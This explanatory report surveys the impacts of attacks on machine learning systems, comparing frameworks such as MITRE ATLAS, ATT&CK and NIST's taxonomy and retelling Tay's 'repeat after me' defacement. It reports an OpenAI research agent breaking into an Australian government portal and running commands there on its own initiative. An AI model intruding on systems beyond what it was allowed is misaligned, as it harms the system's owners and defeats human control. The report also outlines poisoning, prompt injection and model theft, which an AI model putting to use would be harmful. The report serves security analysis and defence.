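# The consequences of attacks on machine learning systems: defacement, denial of service, reputational damage and bypassed security products

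## What counts as an impact of an attack

A machine learning system is software that learns part of its behaviour from data instead of following only rules a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, fraud checks, face recognition gates and chatbots. People attack these systems for much the same reasons they attack other software: to steal something, get past a check, embarrass a company or put a service out of action. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the part learned from data, and much of its literature is about how an attacker fools a model and how a defender might stop it.

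The impact of an attack is its effect on the system, its owner, its users or the public, regardless of the method used. The method is a poor guide to impact, since a clever attack on a photo album may harm nobody and a crude one on a payment system may do great harm.

### The parts of a system and the routes into it

Most machine learning systems have four parts that an attacker might target. The training data are the examples the model learns from. The model is a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are right often enough. The interface is the web page, app or programming connection that takes inputs and returns answers. The fourth part is the ordinary software around these, including servers, databases, code libraries, passwords and whatever program acts on the model's answers. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) gives a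 longer inventory, from access keys and source code to firewalls and routers. An AI agent is a model that can act through tools such as a command line or an email account, so its surrounding software includes everything those tools can reach.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the system unchanged and builds an input that the trained model misjudges, often one that looks ordinary to a person. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, cites stop signs that a vision model mistook for speed limit signs and people in glasses whom a security system misidentified. In a black-box attack, the attacker needs no inside knowledge of the system, only the ability to submit inputs and see the answers.

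Poisoning happens while the model is still learning. The attacker adds bad examples to the training data or alters the model's parameters directly, as a dishonest supplier could. Poisoning can make the model worse at everything or target a few chosen cases. A backdoor is a type of poisoning in which the attacker teaches the model to respond wrongly to a particular pattern, then later puts that pattern into an input.

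Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker can type it into the chat or leave it in a web page or email that the model will read during another task. The second method is called indirect prompt injection.

Model theft is another impact. An attacker who sends enough queries can train a close copy of the model on the answers, without breaking into anything. The copy saves the thief the cost of training and can also be used to test attacks. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warn in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guide for security reviews, that some attackers can probe offline, in which case the owner's logs may not record the probing.

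Machine learning systems are also exposed to ordinary intrusion through weak passwords, unpatched servers and bugs in web applications. Anley's *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, a paper from the security company NCC Group, stresses that these older attacks still apply to every such system and that some take a new form. For example, several popular programming libraries save models in a file format that can carry code, which runs as soon as somebody loads the file, so loading a free model downloaded from the internet may give an attacker control of the machine. NCC Group built working attacks of this kind for several of these libraries.

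Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to older security taxonomies. That limit is sensible for a catalogue of methods specific to machine learning, but not for a study of impact, because a company whose fraud check stops working for a day loses the same amount whether the attacker poisoned the data or guessed an administrator's password.

### From access to harm

The chain from an attack to the harm it causes usually has four links. *Access* is what the attacker can reach or change, for example through permission to send queries, influence over the training data or a stolen password. The *technical effect* is the immediate change in the system, such as a wrong label, an offensive reply or a slow response. The *operational consequence* is what then goes wrong in the work that depends on the system. *External harm* is damage outside the system, such as lost money,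 lost trust or injury to users.

An invented example shows how they connect. Suppose a small manufacturer runs its own spam filter. The filter counts how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, and every night it recounts, taking in the messages that staff marked as junk that day. At the start, the word "invoice" appears in 20 of 1,000 spam messages and in 100 of 1,000 legitimate ones. The filter divides one rate by the other:

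0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2

and multiplies the odds that a message is spam by the result. So "invoice" counts strongly in a message's favour.

Now an attacker sends the firm 500 junk messages over a few weeks, each padded with "invoice" and other words that one of its suppliers always uses. Staff mark them as junk, quite correctly. The word now appears in 520 of 1,500 spam messages, and the sum becomes:

0.347 / 0.10 = 3.47

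The same word now counts against a message. If three words have shifted this much, their combined effect has gone from dividing the odds of spam by 125 to multiplying them by about 42, and the supplier's genuine invoices start going to the junk folder.

The attacker's only access is the ability to send email. The technical effect is a wrong label on one supplier's messages. The operational consequence is that the accounts department stops seeing the supplier's invoices and stops paying them. The external harm falls first on the supplier, who runs short of cash, and perhaps later on the manufacturer, if the supplier halts deliveries.

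Any of these links can fail to lead to the next. If an accountant looks through the junk folder every morning, the accountant loses ten minutes a day and the attack has no further effect. If the firm deletes junk unread, all the later effects follow. An experiment that measures how often a model gives the wrong answer is therefore evidence of a technical effect, but it provides little evidence of whether anyone would have lost money, because that depends on whether the accountant checks the junk folder.

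The example is invented, but Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks on spam classifiers to 2008, two years after similar attacks on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Marshall and colleagues describe a related but more harmful attack, in which an attacker submits a legitimate antivirus program as a malware sample so that the model learns to treat it as malicious and customers lose their protection.

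### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists have long classified attacks by which of three properties the victim loses. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that data and outputs are as they should be. Availability means that legitimate users have timely and reliable access to the service. Vassilev and colleagues use the same division for machine learning, but they follow the field's habit of calling confidentiality "privacy", and they use the term to include the theft of a model as well as the exposure of personal data. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add misuse, where an attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

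The route an attack takes doesn't always determine which security property it violates. Tidjon and Khomh link poisoning to integrity and model theft to confidentiality, which is fine as a first approximation. But Vassilev and colleagues class poisoning that ruins a model for everybody as an attack on availability, and they discuss indirect prompt injection under all three properties.

The technical effect of an attack doesn't entirely determine how to classify its impact either. In the spam example, the filter has lost integrity because its labels are wrong, while the accountant has lost availability because the invoices aren't there when she needs them. Both descriptions are correct, so a useful record states whose loss it means. Marshall and colleagues describe a similar case, in which trolls use certain words until an automated moderator bans those words, and the ban then locks out innocent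 users whose names happen to match.

The consequences of an attack's technical effect depend mostly on who relies on the model's output. If an image model mistakes one object for another, a photo album may put holiday pictures in the wrong folder, a car may misread a stop sign, or a secure door may let a stranger in. The error could be identical in each case, down to the few altered pixels, and the harm would still range from nothing to a death. Similarly, an abusive chatbot reply matters little if only one tester sees it, but it embarrasses the company publicly if it goes out under the company's name, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

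The impact of an attack depends on whether a person reviews the model's output before it is acted on. A doctor can disagree with a model's suggestion, though she might not, but a program that blocks an account whenever a score passes a threshold acts without a human check. Marshall and colleagues therefore tell reviewers to ask what it would take to trick a service into refusing legitimate users.

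### Attacks, accidents and the Medicare portal

Machine learning systems also fail without being attacked. If the supplier in the example redesigns its invoices, the filter may misjudge them as badly as it did after the poisoning and delay payment just as long. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures from their taxonomy. Their definitions of lost integrity and lost availability both require deliberate interference, so a workable test is whether someone meant to make the system misbehave.

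Attacks and accidents belong in separate records, even when the damage is the same, because an attacker may study the repair and come back. An attacker may also choose the week when a failure does the most harm.

In June 2026 an incident in Australia fell awkwardly across this line. OpenAI had given an internal AI agent, one without the usual safeguards of its public models, the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, records that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal of the government agency Services Australia, between about four and five in the morning of 19 June. (In the United States it was still 18 June, the date that some reports give.)

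The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) adds that the information taken has since become public, and that it is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law.

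For Services Australia, this was an intrusion. Someone else's software read files it had no right to read, which is a loss of confidentiality, and wrote one, which is a small loss of integrity. It is much harder to find an attack from OpenAI's side. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), attributes the breach to the behaviour of the company's own models during internal training and evaluation. On that account, the AI system intruded on a web server without anyone having poisoned the model or injected a prompt.

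The Medicare breach is therefore not an attack on a machine learning system, and a catalogue of such attacks should leave it out or clearly mark it as something else. If evidence emerged that the agent had read a planted instruction on a web page, the breach would count as prompt injection, even though the files on the server would be the same. That result is uncomfortable, but it follows from defining an attack by intent.

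The case is still relevant because its consequences were much larger than its direct effects. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". His government announced a dedicated AI regulator with power to impose penalties. It also accepted a review's recommendations, including that it consider reforming the criminal law. One option was a "failure to prevent" offence for developers who don't take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct. Such an offence would seem to fit cases where there is damage and a responsible company but no attacker.

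### Four questions, in order

An analyst describing an impact starts with what changed. This can be hard to determine, since a poisoned mail filter keeps sorting mail and reports no error. Marshall and colleagues suggest that teams ask in advance how they would know if someone had tampered with their data, or if their outputs were wrong but triggered no alarm. A finding of "no evidence of access" is also only as reliable as the logs it is based on.

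The next step is to identify who was affected. The owner is the most obvious, followed by the users, but the assessment must also include people who never interact with the system, like the unpaid supplier. Their losses are easy to miss because the owner doesn't measure them.

The third question, how long it lasted, has more than one answer. In the Medicare case, the break-in took about an hour. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, 54 days later, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Information Age found that the email then sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. For the poisoned spam filter, the impact lasts from the first night of recounting with the bad messages until a clean version replaces the filter, though the attacker may have stopped sending anything long before.

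Finally, impacts differ in whether they can be undone. A service that has stopped can restart. If a model has been poisoned, its owner has to find and remove the bad examples and retrain it, or go back to an earlier version. Marshall and colleagues point out that this takes records good enough to trace when the bad data came in. Leaked data and stolen models are worse, since nobody can recall the copies. Repairing the system also doesn't undo harm outside it. The manufacturer can retrain its filter and have it working again in an afternoon, but that won't help the supplier if it has already gone out of business.

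## Choosing a framework to name the impacts

Answering the four questions lets an analyst describe one incident accurately, but to compare it with others, she needs names that other people use in the same way. Several organizations have published sets of names for attacks on machine learning. The sets are hard to match because some classify attacks by the property the victim loses, some by the attacker's aim, and some by the weakness that let the attacker in. Only MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a long list of consequences, and that list mixes consequences with methods.

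### Integrity and availability violations

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) offered a taxonomy of attacks on systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) counts it among the earliest works on the subject and summarises it as three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which corrupt the training data, from exploratory attacks, which target the trained model. Specificity separates attacks on a few chosen inputs from attacks on any input. Only the third axis, security violation, concerns impact.

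On that axis, integrity and availability have narrower meanings than usual. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) defines them for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. In an integrity violation, the classifier lets a bad item through, and the attacker reaches the service or resource it protects. In an availability violation, the classifier blocks a good item, and legitimate users lose access to that service or resource. The extended version of the taxonomy adds a privacy violation, in which the attacker gets confidential information out of the classifier.

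Under this scheme, poisoning the spam filter in the invented example is a causative, targeted availability attack, because it blocks one supplier's genuine invoices. In everyday security language, the filter's wrong labels would also count as lost integrity. The 2006 vocabulary removes that ambiguity because only the direction of the mistake matters, and an operator can count the mistakes in each direction. This vocabulary is hard to improve on for anything that works as a gate, such as a malware scanner or a fraud check.

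The framework works less well for models that do more than sort inputs. A chatbot that insults its users, for example, isn't admitting or refusing anything. The line between integrity and availability violations also blurs, because users of a model whose answers are all wrong have in effect lost the service. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) defines availability as access to the model's output or to an action the output triggers, and concludes that attacks on integrity and availability are closely related in goal and method.

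The taxonomy also included exploratory availability attacks, which put a trained model out of action without interfering with its training. Researchers largely ignored this category for years. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that such attacks are possible in some applications but "not currently considered to be of interest". Today they are the main subject of two entries in ATLAS, one for outages and one for inflated bills.

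### ATT&CK and the word "defacement"

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government, has a catalogue called ATT&CK that describes what intruders do in ordinary computer networks. Each tactic is an aim the attacker has at one stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and each technique is a way of pursuing that aim. The word "defacement" in discussions of machine learning comes from the tactic called Impact.

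MITRE's *Defacement* (2019) defines the technique as changing visual content inside or outside an organisation's network. The attacker may want to deliver a message, intimidate someone or claim credit for an intrusion, perhaps falsely. MITRE classes the impact as a loss of integrity. A separate entry for external defacement, MITRE's *Defacement* (2020), gives public websites as the common target and adds that users may come to distrust the system. ATT&CK therefore includes reputational damage, but only as a possible result of a technique.

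The definition of defacement fits a hijacked chatbot by analogy, because the public sees content under the owner's name that the owner rejects. Unlike a website vandal, who replaces a page the owner wrote, someone who provokes a chatbot into abuse may not have altered any stored content.

ATT&CK's great advantage is that security teams already use it. It also covers the guessed passwords and unpatched servers through which many attackers will reach a machine learning system. It is no longer limited to conventional systems, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques among the additions in version 20, released on 13 October 2026. ATT&CK is enough for an intrusion in which the model is just another file on a server.

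### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of 2020

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE published a catalogue of attacks that ATT&CK didn't then cover. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the project's front page, lists 42 contributors from 12 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus and the University of Toronto. Twenty of the contributors worked at Microsoft.

Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Security analysts, the people best placed to help, mostly saw the risk as futuristic. The two organisations therefore gave the new matrix the same layout as ATT&CK, so that analysts wouldn't have to learn another framework.

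The Impact column of MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) has five entries. Two are specific to machine learning:

- Defacement, where the attacker uses inputs to subvert the system "for fun". The example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot, which the entry treats as a case of poisoned training data. Evasion and known bugs in development software are other routes.
- Denial of Service, with the example of sponge examples, which are inputs built to make a language system waste energy.

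The other three apply to any computer: Stolen Intellectual Property, Data Encrypted for Impact (mainly ransomware) and an entry for shutting down or rebooting machines.

Defining defacement by the attacker's amusement was a weak choice. If somebody had paid the trolls to make Tay racist, the attack would not have been for fun, but Microsoft would have had the same problem.

MITRE called the matrix a "first cut attempt" and warned that it lists only techniques already known to work and is not a framework for ranking risks. Its column of five equal boxes doesn't mean that ransomware and a rude chatbot deserve equal attention. The warning about ranking still applies to ATLAS, which has no severity field, so anyone who wants a severity score needs another method.

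### The nine Impact techniques in ATLAS

The matrix grew into MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, the last of which is Impact. MITRE describes Impact as the stage where an attacker tries to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy" AI systems and data.

Nine techniques belong to it. MITRE also grades each by the evidence behind it, as feasible, demonstrated or realized, in rising order.

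| Technique | Entered | Maturity | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model | 13 May 2021 | Realized | None |
| Denial of AI Service | 13 May 2021 | Demonstrated | None |
| Erode AI Model Integrity | 13 May 2021 | Realized | None |
| Cost Harvesting | 13 May 2021 | Feasible | Excessive Queries, Resource-Intensive Queries, Agentic Resource Consumption (all 30 March 2026, feasible) |
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | 13 May 2021 | Feasible | None |
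| External Harms | 27 October 2022 | Realized | Financial, Societal and User Harm (25 October 2023, realized); Reputational Harm (25 October 2023, demonstrated); AI Intellectual Property Theft (13 May 2021, realized) |
| Erode Dataset Integrity | 12 March 2025 | Demonstrated | None |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 25 November 2025 | Realized | None |
| Machine Compromise | 30 March 2026 | Demonstrated | Local AI Agent (30 March 2026, demonstrated); AI Artifacts (30 March 2026, feasible) |

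*Evade AI Model* covers any input that stops a model from correctly identifying what it is shown, including a deepfake presented to a system that expects a real face. MITRE lists it under Initial Access and Defense Evasion as well as Impact. Fooling a face check may be the whole attack, if the attacker only wants what the check protects, or the first step in a longer one. An analyst who finds an evasion therefore still has to determine what the attacker did next.

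In *Erode AI Model Integrity*, the attacker degrades a model's performance with adversarial inputs so that people lose confidence in it over time. The victim wastes money trying to repair the system and doing its work by hand. In *Erode Dataset Integrity*, the attacker corrupts part of a dataset so that its users trust it less and spend time correcting errors. This can happen before anyone has trained a model on the data.

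*Denial of AI Service* means degrading or shutting down a service with a flood of requests or with inputs that demand a lot of useless computation. *Cost Harvesting* uses much the same means to run up the owner's bill. Its sub-techniques cover many small queries, a few that need heavy computation, and instructions that push an AI agent into needless tool calls or endless loops. MITRE distinguishes it from resource hijacking, in which the attacker wants to use the computing power himself. The boundary with denial of service is much less clear, because the cost-harvesting entry also lists outages among the results. The attacker's intent is the best way to tell the two apart, but the victim may never learn it.

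In *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, the attacker wastes staff time by sending junk that raises the number of detections, so analysts have to clear false alarms. Against an AI agent, the attacker can trigger large numbers of trivial actions that each need a person's approval.

*External Harms* is the broadest entry. It covers damage outside the attacked system, whether to the organisation, its users or the public, and its sub-techniques say who suffers and how:

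- *Financial Harm* is a loss of money or property through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay the attacker.
- *Reputational Harm* is a decline in the public's view of an organisation and its trust in it.
- *Societal Harm* reaches the general public or a vulnerable group. MITRE's example is children seeing vulgar content.
- *User Harm* falls on individual victims instead of on the organisation, and may be financial or reputational.
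- *AI Intellectual Property Theft* is economic harm to the owner from the theft of models, training data or similar material.

The two newest techniques reflect the spread of AI agents. In *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, the attacker uses an agent's tools to destroy files or data. In *Machine Compromise*, the attacker exploits an AI component to take over the computer it runs on. The component may be an agent with broad permissions (*Local AI Agent*) or a model file containing malware (*AI Artifacts*).

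These nine entries describe different stages between access and harm. Evade AI Model names a technical effect, Spamming AI System with Chaff Data describes an operational consequence, and External Harms covers what happens outside the system. One incident can therefore correctly fall under two or three entries. ATLAS is stricter about excluding earlier steps. It puts training data poisoning under Persistence and prompt injection under Execution, so neither counts as an impact.

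The definitions also leave gaps. The supplier's loss in the spam example doesn't meet the definition of Financial Harm because it involved no theft, fraud, forgery or extortion. The supplier also isn't the attacked organisation or one of its users. External Harms is broad enough to cover the case, but no sub-technique fits it well.

A shorter list is sometimes enough. The threat model for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent project, names only three threats under the ATLAS Impact tactic: unauthorised command execution, resource exhaustion and reputational damage. For each threat, it records the attack vector, the affected components, the existing defences and the remaining risk. The project ranks the threats with its own matrix.

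### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE introduced the labels in September 2025. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is demonstrated if it has worked in a red team exercise, where testers play attackers, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system. It is realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Since spring 2026, users of the ATLAS website have been able to filter the matrix by label.

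The labels help separate laboratory results from real incidents, but they don't measure frequency or damage. A single incident is enough to make a technique "realized". Cost Harvesting entered the catalogue in 2021 and still has the lowest grade, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence before spending heavily on defenses against it. Attackers may still have used it without any public record, since victims have little incentive to publish their bills.

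Some labels also look out of date. MITRE labels Reputational Harm only "demonstrated", although Tay embarrassed Microsoft in 2016 and the 2020 matrix used Tay as its example of defacement. Outside the Impact tactic, MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing "feasible", although the entry cites a reported $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup. A strict reading of the definitions might explain the phishing label, since the fraudsters deceived people and not an AI system, but it doesn't explain the Reputational Harm label. The safest course is to treat each label as a minimum.

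Labels and entries can also change quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a move to monthly releases and report that one recent phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A record that cites an ATLAS identifier should therefore also give the release number.

### Where theft fits

Roughly speaking, ATLAS puts stolen models under Impact and leaked data under Exfiltration, the tactic for getting information out. The division is not exact because ATLAS separates the act of copying a model from the loss it causes.

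One example is the distillation campaign against Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which ATLAS lists as case study AML.CS0056. Distillation means copying a model by training another on its answers. Under MITRE's definitions, the copying is Extract AI Model, an Exfiltration technique, and Anthropic's loss is AI Intellectual Property Theft, a sub-technique of External Harms and therefore an Impact. Both are realized. Claude could keep giving every user correct answers throughout such a campaign, so neither integrity nor availability describes what Anthropic lost.

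It is debatable whether model theft belongs under Impact. In 2020 Microsoft reported that model stealing was not the attacker's end goal but led to evasion. A fraudster who copies a bank's fraud model, for example, wants to practise against it in private, so the theft can be seen as preparation for a later impact. A competitor who distils a model, however, wants the copy itself. The 2020 matrix reflected this uncertainty by mentioning model theft in its Reconnaissance, Exfiltration and Impact columns.

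The 2020 matrix also distinguished between extraction, which gives a copy as good as the original, and replication, which gives a weaker one. Distillation would often count as replication. The distinction mattered little for impact, because the matrix treated both as ways to steal intellectual property, and a competitor can still take customers with a model that is nearly as good.

Leaked data has no comparable entry under Impact. MITRE puts LLM Data Leakage, in which prompts lead a language model to reveal private or proprietary information, under Exfiltration. That tactic also includes two attacks on a model's training data, one that determines whether a particular person's record was in it and one that reconstructs parts of it. MITRE probably classifies these attacks this way because it defines Impact mainly as a loss of availability or integrity. Its description of Impact mentions a breach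 of confidentiality only as something an attacker may use an impact to conceal.

An analyst can still use ATLAS to record the harm that follows a leak. Suppose an attacker steals the scans a hospital used to train a diagnostic model. ATLAS classifies the theft itself as Exfiltration. The hospital's loss of a dataset that was expensive to collect counts as AI Intellectual Property Theft, and if someone then blackmails the patients, that counts as User Harm. If nobody blackmails them, ATLAS has no Impact entry for their loss of privacy, which most patients would still consider a harm.

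### The NIST, Microsoft and OWASP alternatives

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the attacker's objective, which can be a loss of availability, integrity or privacy, or the misuse of a generative system. The campaign against Claude belongs under privacy. The four objectives are stable and easy to remember, which makes the scheme a good choice for comparing research papers or summarising many incidents. It is weaker for recording impact, because the result of an attack can differ from its objective. A failed attack has no impact, and an attempt to fool a model may crash it instead.

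Microsoft wrote its taxonomy of failure modes for engineers and policymakers, with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The taxonomy separates failures that an attacker causes from failures that nobody intended, so it suits incidents like the Medicare breach, where an AI system did damage without any sign of an attacker, better than the attack catalogues do. However, most of the names in the intentional group describe methods, such as poisoning and model stealing. In 2025, Microsoft published a second taxonomy for systems of AI agents, which divides failures into security and safety.

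Microsoft's review guide may be more helpful than either taxonomy for a team that has a product but has not yet had an incident. Marshall and colleagues ask in plain language what trolling would look like for the product, what would follow if someone copied the model, and whether an attacker could damage the company's reputation. Those questions come close to naming impacts directly. Marshall and colleagues also treat any scenario that could physically or psychologically harm users as a catastrophic risk, a priority the taxonomies don't set.

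OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, keeps top-ten lists of risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Unbounded Consumption. Unbounded Consumption covers outages, inflated bills and the copying of a model through queries, which ATLAS splits between three techniques. A separate list for AI agents includes Agent Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse. Developers can use these lists as checklists of things to fix. They can fix a weakness without knowing whether an attacker would use it to damage the company's reputation or its finances, but someone recording an incident needs to make that distinction.

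### The four impacts in each scheme

| Scheme | Defacement | Denial of service and inflated bills | Reputational damage | Bypassed security product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, as extended | No clear place | Availability violation if users lose access; no place for the bill | No entry | Integrity violation |
| ATT&CK | Defacement | Endpoint or Network Denial of Service | No entry; a possible result of defacement | Outside Impact |
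| Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (2020) | Defacement | Denial of Service | No entry | Evasion Attack, outside Impact |
| ATLAS 2026.07 | No entry; nearest are Reputational Harm and Erode AI Model Integrity | Denial of AI Service; Cost Harvesting | Reputational Harm | Evade AI Model |
| NIST (2025) | Integrity, or misuse | Availability | No objective of its own | Integrity |
| Microsoft's first failure-mode taxonomy | By cause, such as poisoning | No mode of its own | No mode of its own | Perturbation attack |
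| OWASP lists | By cause, such as Prompt Injection | Unbounded Consumption | No entry | By cause, if the product uses a language model |

Only ATLAS has a separate entry for reputational damage. The other frameworks' omission is understandable, because an attacker can damage a reputation only indirectly, by causing something that people may hear about and blame on the owner. Schemes that catalogue attackers' actions have no natural place for such a result, however much it matters to the owner.

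Defacement had an entry in 2020 but has none in the current ATLAS, and neither of the nearest substitutes fits well. Reputational Harm applies only if the public thinks less of the owner, which may not happen when a chatbot insults one customer who finds it funny. Erode AI Model Integrity suits a model that an attacker has degraded over time, but a single prompt can produce an offensive reply from a model that otherwise works properly.

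ATLAS is still the best choice for someone who has to file a case. It has stable identifiers, a growing set of comparable cases and the only list that includes impacts outside the attacked system. The word "defacement" is worth keeping in the written description so that later readers can search for it. If the attacker also broke into ordinary servers, ATT&CK has better terms for that part of the attack. An operator of a spam filter or malware scanner should add how many bad items it let through and how many good items it blocked, since ATLAS labels don't include these numbers.

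## Defacement: a system made to say what its owner rejects

An attacker defaces a machine learning system by making it publish content that its owner rejects, and often needs only the text box that every user gets. The best-known case is Microsoft's Tay, which was online for about 16 hours in 2016. People still disagree about what its users did to it.

### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on Wednesday, 23 March 2016, on Twitter and two messaging services, Kik and GroupMe. Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American, and Microsoft wanted it to entertain people aged 18 to 24 while researching conversation. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people.

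Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), partly from posts on the anonymous message board 4chan. A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00. For nearly six hours its users provoked the bot more or less at random. This got them some laughs but, in Thomas's view, did Tay no lasting damage. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on an undocumented command that made Tay copy whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan, with a working example.

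After that, anyone could dictate a tweet. Tay's account was soon posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Tay had more than 50,000 followers and posted nearly 100,000 tweets in under 24 hours, according to an article preserved in the AI Incident Database. Over 16 hours, that is about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out. Microsoft took the bot offline and deleted the offending tweets.

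Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement quoted by Public Radio Tulsa (2016). On 25 March it published a fuller apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Microsoft said that it had filtered and stress-tested Tay and studied how different groups of users interacted with it, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The company took full responsibility but didn't say what the vulnerability was.

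Reason (2016) doubted that the users had coordinated much. The 4chan posts suggest loose coordination, since people shared a method and encouraged each other, apparently without any plan. The users count as attackers either way, because they meant Tay to misbehave.

A week later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Nobody seems to have attacked the bot this time, but it tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. It then got stuck sending its roughly 200,000 followers the same message several times a second, saying that they were too fast and should take a rest.

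### How much Tay learned from its users

The popular account is that internet users taught Tay to be racist, while the rival account is that Tay learned almost nothing and only repeated what people dictated.

In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer argued that users had dictated Tay's offensive tweets. He looked at tens of thousands of its tweets and found that the objectionable ones almost always followed a "repeat after me". Trolls then took a screenshot of only the last line, so the words looked like Tay's own. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, so nobody can check how often this happened. But The Verge, whose article is also preserved in the AI Incident Database, searched through the tweets and concluded that users had dictated many of the nastiest.

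Thomas first wrote that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and that Tay could reuse and remix them. He withdrew the claim in an update to the same post because he could find no later tweet in which Tay had reused them.

The case that Tay learned from its users rests partly on its design. One of its developers had told BuzzFeed that talking to Tay made it smarter, and Reason took this to mean that Tay drew on racist remarks when it answered other people. Tay also posted offensive tweets that nobody had dictated. In the usual example, a user asked during a dull conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A second account in the AI Incident Database treats this reply as language that Tay had absorbed from the trolls.

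That example doesn't show that users taught the bot anything. Thomas pointed out that a program trained on a large body of text could easily produce such a sentence by linking Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and then putting Gervais in the wrong place. If so, the fault was there before any trolls arrived. The example does show that the bot did more than repeat users' words, because nobody dictated the insult.

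Better evidence would be a record of one person using a phrase with a chatbot and the chatbot later repeating it to someone else. Thomas quotes a developer who found such evidence for a different chatbot. That bot turned racist a day or two after its launch, and the developer used the logs to trace the change to a single vitriolic user. The developer left it running to see whether it would recover. Months later it had improved a good deal but still occasionally said something racist.

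No such trail for Tay is public. The available evidence suggests that users dictated most of the worst tweets, but it is unclear whether Tay also learned some racism from them. Microsoft's logs could presumably show whether it did. In its apology, Microsoft referred to one specific vulnerability, which fits a faulty command better than gradual corruption, but it also said that AI systems feed off their interactions with people.

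The command's origin is even less certain. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas proposed that Microsoft had reused rules from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot, and had failed to remove this one. He had no access to Tay's code. When he tried "repeat after me" on the basic version of ALICE, it answered with three dots, and it echoed him only when he used "repeat this". Old chatbots had rules of this kind, but the match with Tay is loose, and Ottenheimer went too far in calling it "scientific proof".

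The dispute matters because each account calls for a different repair. If Tay only echoed users, Microsoft could have deleted the command, or blocked it from repeating certain words, and restored the bot within a day. Retraining would not have helped. If Tay learned from users, deleting the command would have left the racism in place, and Microsoft would have had to clean up the poisoned model and stop the bot from learning from users without supervision. If the Gervais tweet came from the original training text, an earlier version would have had the same fault. MITRE's 2020 label for the case, poisoned training data, is right only if Tay learned from users.

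### Defacing a chatbot and defacing a website

Every visitor to a defaced website sees the vandal's page until the owner puts the original back. A good backup makes that quick, although the vandal can return if the owner hasn't fixed the vulnerability.

Restoring a backup does not help when a chatbot only echoes its users, because there is nothing to put back. A backup of Tay would have contained the same "repeat after me" command. If the bot has learned from its users, a backup helps provided the owner knows when the bad conversations began, but restoring it also discards anything useful the bot has learned since. Backups work best when someone has tampered with the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. Like a home page, the prompt is stored text that affects everybody at once, and the owner can restore the old version.

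The fault behind a defacement lasts until the owner fixes it or shuts down the bot, but the outputs remain available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Microsoft deleted Tay's tweets, for example, and they are still easy to find.

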